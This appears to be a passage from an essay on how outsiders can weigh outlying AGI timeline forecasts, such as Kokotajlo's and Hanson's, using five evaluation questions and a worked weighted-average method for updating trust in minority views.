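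People give better evidence of sincerity when they say or do something against their own interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result, which is hard to explain as self-interest. But he now leads an organisation known for early forecasts, so moving to a much later date might be against his interests. He did publish later dates in 2025, which is a reason to take his revisions in both directions more seriously. For a professional sceptic, the equivalent would be publicly admitting that AI had done something they had said it couldn't do.

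### Five questions

An outsider can ask these questions about any outlying forecast:

1. **Which of its inputs are measured?** The number of measurements matters less than whether the date depends on them. If changing one guess moves the date by decades, precise data elsewhere won't help much.
2. **What did the view predict that its rivals did not?** An explanation of past events counts for less, because people can fit one afterwards. But a model that can't even explain the past is worse. A commenter under *When reporting AI timelines* made this complaint about "bio anchors", a 2020 model that based AGI dates on comparisons with the computing done by brains and by evolution. As far as the commenter could recall, its developers hadn't checked it against the history of AI.
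3. **What would change it?** A good answer names something that could happen within a few years and says how far the forecast would move.
4. **Who reached it independently?** The best support comes from people who used different data and had no particular reason to want the same answer.
5. **Does it survive another reference class?** A date that looks reasonable only when AI is compared with electricity, or only when it is compared with the Industrial Revolution, depends heavily on that choice.

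Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder in about 2028 does fairly well on the first four criteria. It starts from a measured trend, though the level that trend must reach to produce an automated coder is a guess. His 2021 essay predicted several developments that few others expected, and he has published how far other assumptions would move his date. Kwa's similar result is only partly independent support, because he works at METR, the source of Kokotajlo's trend.

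The forecast looks less plausible when the reference class is self-driving cars. In the mid-2010s several companies expected to have these ready by about 2020. A decade later driverless taxis operated in some cities, but nearly all cars still needed a driver. If coding resembles driving, the last few abilities could take longer to develop than all the earlier ones. But coding mistakes usually do less harm than crashes, and a company can test a program thousands of times before using it. So this comparison is a stronger reason to widen the forecast towards later years than to reject it.

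Hanson's 2012 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away is poorly supported. It relied on researchers' impressions and on an assumption of steady progress that has since failed for language. Müller and Bostrom's survey from about the same time gave a much earlier median, so other experts weren't reaching his answer independently. The estimate also depends on the choice of reference class, since Hanson's own work on past growth transitions pointed to an earlier date. He could make the estimate easier to test by asking researchers the same question again. If they now said their subfields had come half the distance to human-level ability, the implied date would be much earlier.

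This verdict covers only one late estimate, and an old one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic change, and their forecast would do better on the first question because it rests on better data about how technologies spread. It would do less well on the third, because decades might pass before anyone could say it was wrong.

### Giving a minority view some weight

An outsider can give a promising minority forecast some weight without adopting it. *Sequence vs cluster thinking*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts two ways of handling such cases. In "sequence thinking", a person follows one chain of reasoning to its conclusion. In "cluster thinking", they reach several conclusions from different perspectives and weigh them against each other, taking into account how uncertain each one is.

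Karnofsky (2014), in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, thought that cluster thinkers often have reasonable beliefs about subjects they know little about, but improve less with further study. Sequence thinkers may start with naive questions and eventually understand the subject better. If he is right, cluster thinking suits outsiders, but a field also needs specialists who are willing to follow one argument a long way.

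A weighted average is the simplest way to put this into numbers. Suppose a panel of experts gives AGI a 10% chance by some year, and a minority gives it 70%. The outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the minority's view is the better guide. The combined forecast is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16%.

Under the equal-weight view, someone who regarded the two groups as peers would estimate 40%. The outsider's estimate is much closer to the panel's, but it is still more than 1.5 times what it would be if the outsider ignored the minority.

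Now something happens that was twice as likely under the minority's view as under the panel's. The odds that the minority is the better guide rise from 1 : 9 to 2 : 9, or about 18%. If neither group changes its own forecast, the new combination is

0.82 × 10% + 0.18 × 70% = 21%.

More observations of the same strength would have these effects:

| Observations favouring the minority | Trust in the minority | Combined forecast |
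|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 16% |
| 1 | 18% | 21% |
| 2 | 31% | 28% |
| 3 | 47% | 38% |
| 4 | 64% | 48% |

The table assumes that the observations are independent given each view. An observation can also lower trust in the minority's view. If the first one had been half as likely under that view as under the majority's, trust would have fallen to about 5% and the forecast to 13%.

The starting figure of 10% is a judgement, and the five questions can only help a reader choose it. The forecast isn't very sensitive to that choice, since trust of 5% would give 13% and trust of 20% would give 22%. The reader also gives this weight to the view and its evidence rather than to whoever holds it, so the method doesn't require the kind of deference to a famous forecaster that Garfinkel criticised.

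Other minorities need a share too. If the outsider also gives 10% to a late view that puts the chance at 1%, the panel's share falls to 80% and the result is

0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% + 0.1 × 1% = 15%.

The late minority lowers the forecast by only one point, because the panel already thought AGI by that year was unlikely. For a later year, when the panel's forecast was 80%, the same late view would lower it much more. All the shares must add up to 100%, which also prevents a large number of confident but poorly supported forecasts from moving the result without limit.

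Giving a small weight to an early forecast changes the chances for the next few years much more than it changes the median. For example, a panel might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, along with the LEAP experts' conditional figures of 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. If a tenth of the weight then goes to a minority that puts the chance at 70% by 2032 and is nearly certain of AGI by 2050, the chance by 2032 rises from 10% to 16%, but the median moves only about two years earlier, to around 2048. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI in the early 2030s would miss most of the minority's influence by looking only at the median.
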